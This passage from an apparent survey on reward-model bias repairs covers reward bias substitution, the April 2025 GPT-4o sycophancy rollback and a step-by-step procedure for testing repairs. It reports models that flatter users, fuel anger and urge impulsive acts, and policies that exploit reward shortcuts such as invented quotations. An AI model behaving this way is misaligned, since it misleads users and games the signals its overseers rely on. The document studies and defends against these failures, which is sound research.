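- Thirteen did not isolate the repair's effect on a policy's quality.

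In the survey, reward-model ensembles and CROME are in the middle group, and Ng and colleagues' method and Liu and colleagues' robust optimization are in the last. These placements reflect missing evidence and don't mean the methods failed. For CROME, the only side effects measured in policies were average length and refusals of harmless requests, which rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points. No work in the survey measured a trained policy's confidence, although that is the side effect a length repair seems most likely to have.

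### A release that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company completed the release on April 25, concluded by April 27 that something was wrong, and began withdrawing the update on April 28.

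OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made this worse because they can favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the causes.

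The update changed the balance between parts of the reward, which allowed a shortcut that one part had been suppressing. Reward bias substitution involves the same kind of dependence between parts, but in the strict sense it results from an attempt to remove a known bias, which this update was not.

Tests on fixed prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

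The user trial examined the new model's own responses, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend, but still missed the problem. It measured quality with signals such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, which were close to what the new reward had trained the model to raise. A quality measure that shares the reward's bias will show an improvement when the policy exploits that bias.

Afterwards, the company added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good.

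### A test procedure

Developers can use these results to test a repair before relying on it. The following procedure extends Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations:

1. **List the features to track before training.** Include length, stated confidence and sycophancy, along with any suspicious features that red-teaming found. Measure how each one correlates with the repaired feature in the reference policy's responses, since a strong correlation is a warning of substitution.
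2. **Optimize against both rewards.** Train one policy on the original reward and one on the repaired reward, with the same prompts, KL penalty and number of steps. Use several random seeds. If training costs too much, compare the responses that each reward picks in best-of-n sampling.
3. **Repeat with a second reference policy** from a different model family, and report the results separately.
4. **Measure every listed feature in the new responses**, comparing responses to the same prompts.
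5. **Report the reward's scale** as the standard deviation of scores on a fixed set of responses, before and after the repair.
6. **Measure quality independently**, with people or exact checks that played no part in building the reward, on more than one kind of task.

Sycophancy is worth measuring even when the repair targets length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A preference for short answers could therefore favour agreement, though sycophancy did not change significantly in the length-penalty experiment.

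The number of responses determines how small a change developers can detect. With 1,600 independent responses from each policy, they have about an 80% chance of detecting a change of a tenth of a standard deviation. That calculation ignores differences between training runs, which were the larger source of uncertainty in the length-penalty experiment, so extra runs may help more than extra responses. Tracking more features also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent features and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one appears to change when none has. Developers can check any apparent change on a fresh set of responses.

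If quality falls after a repair, developers can apply the repair at partial strength, for example by subtracting only a quarter or half of the estimated effect of length. If some partial repair gives better quality than no repair, the full repair was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

The data used to fit the repair can matter as much as its strength. In a simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, the reward was a curved function of the targeted feature, so the feature's estimated weight depended on which values appeared in the audit data. The estimate was 1.0 with one audit set and −1.4 with another. Removing the estimated effect caused harmful substitution in the first case and a success with a side effect in the second. Developers can check for this by fitting the repair on two different datasets, such as one labeled by humans and one labeled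 by a language model, and testing both versions.

### What a pass leaves open

When a repair passes, the test has detected no substitution among the listed features under the conditions tested, but the policy may have moved to a shortcut that nobody listed. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) examined the same reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used in the length-penalty experiment. It found 10 features that the reward model favoured and a language-model judge disfavoured, including invented quotations from named officials and triple spaces between words, which few developers would have thought to track.

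Averages can also hide a change. If a policy becomes overconfident on medical questions and equally underconfident on history questions, its average confidence stays the same. Developers can catch this by breaking results down by topic and looking at the extremes. A rare but disastrous response would barely affect any average, so people also need to read some of the highest-scoring responses.

The amount of optimization also limits what the test can detect. Best-of-64 sampling would select a response that occurs once in 100,000 samples for at most about one prompt in 1,560. A short training run can amplify such a response much more, but might end before the policy discovers it, as Wang, Hao and colleagues found with planted flaws. Developers who plan a longer run than the one they tested should keep measuring the same features and quality throughout that run, and repeat the comparison whenever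 they change the reward or the reference policy.
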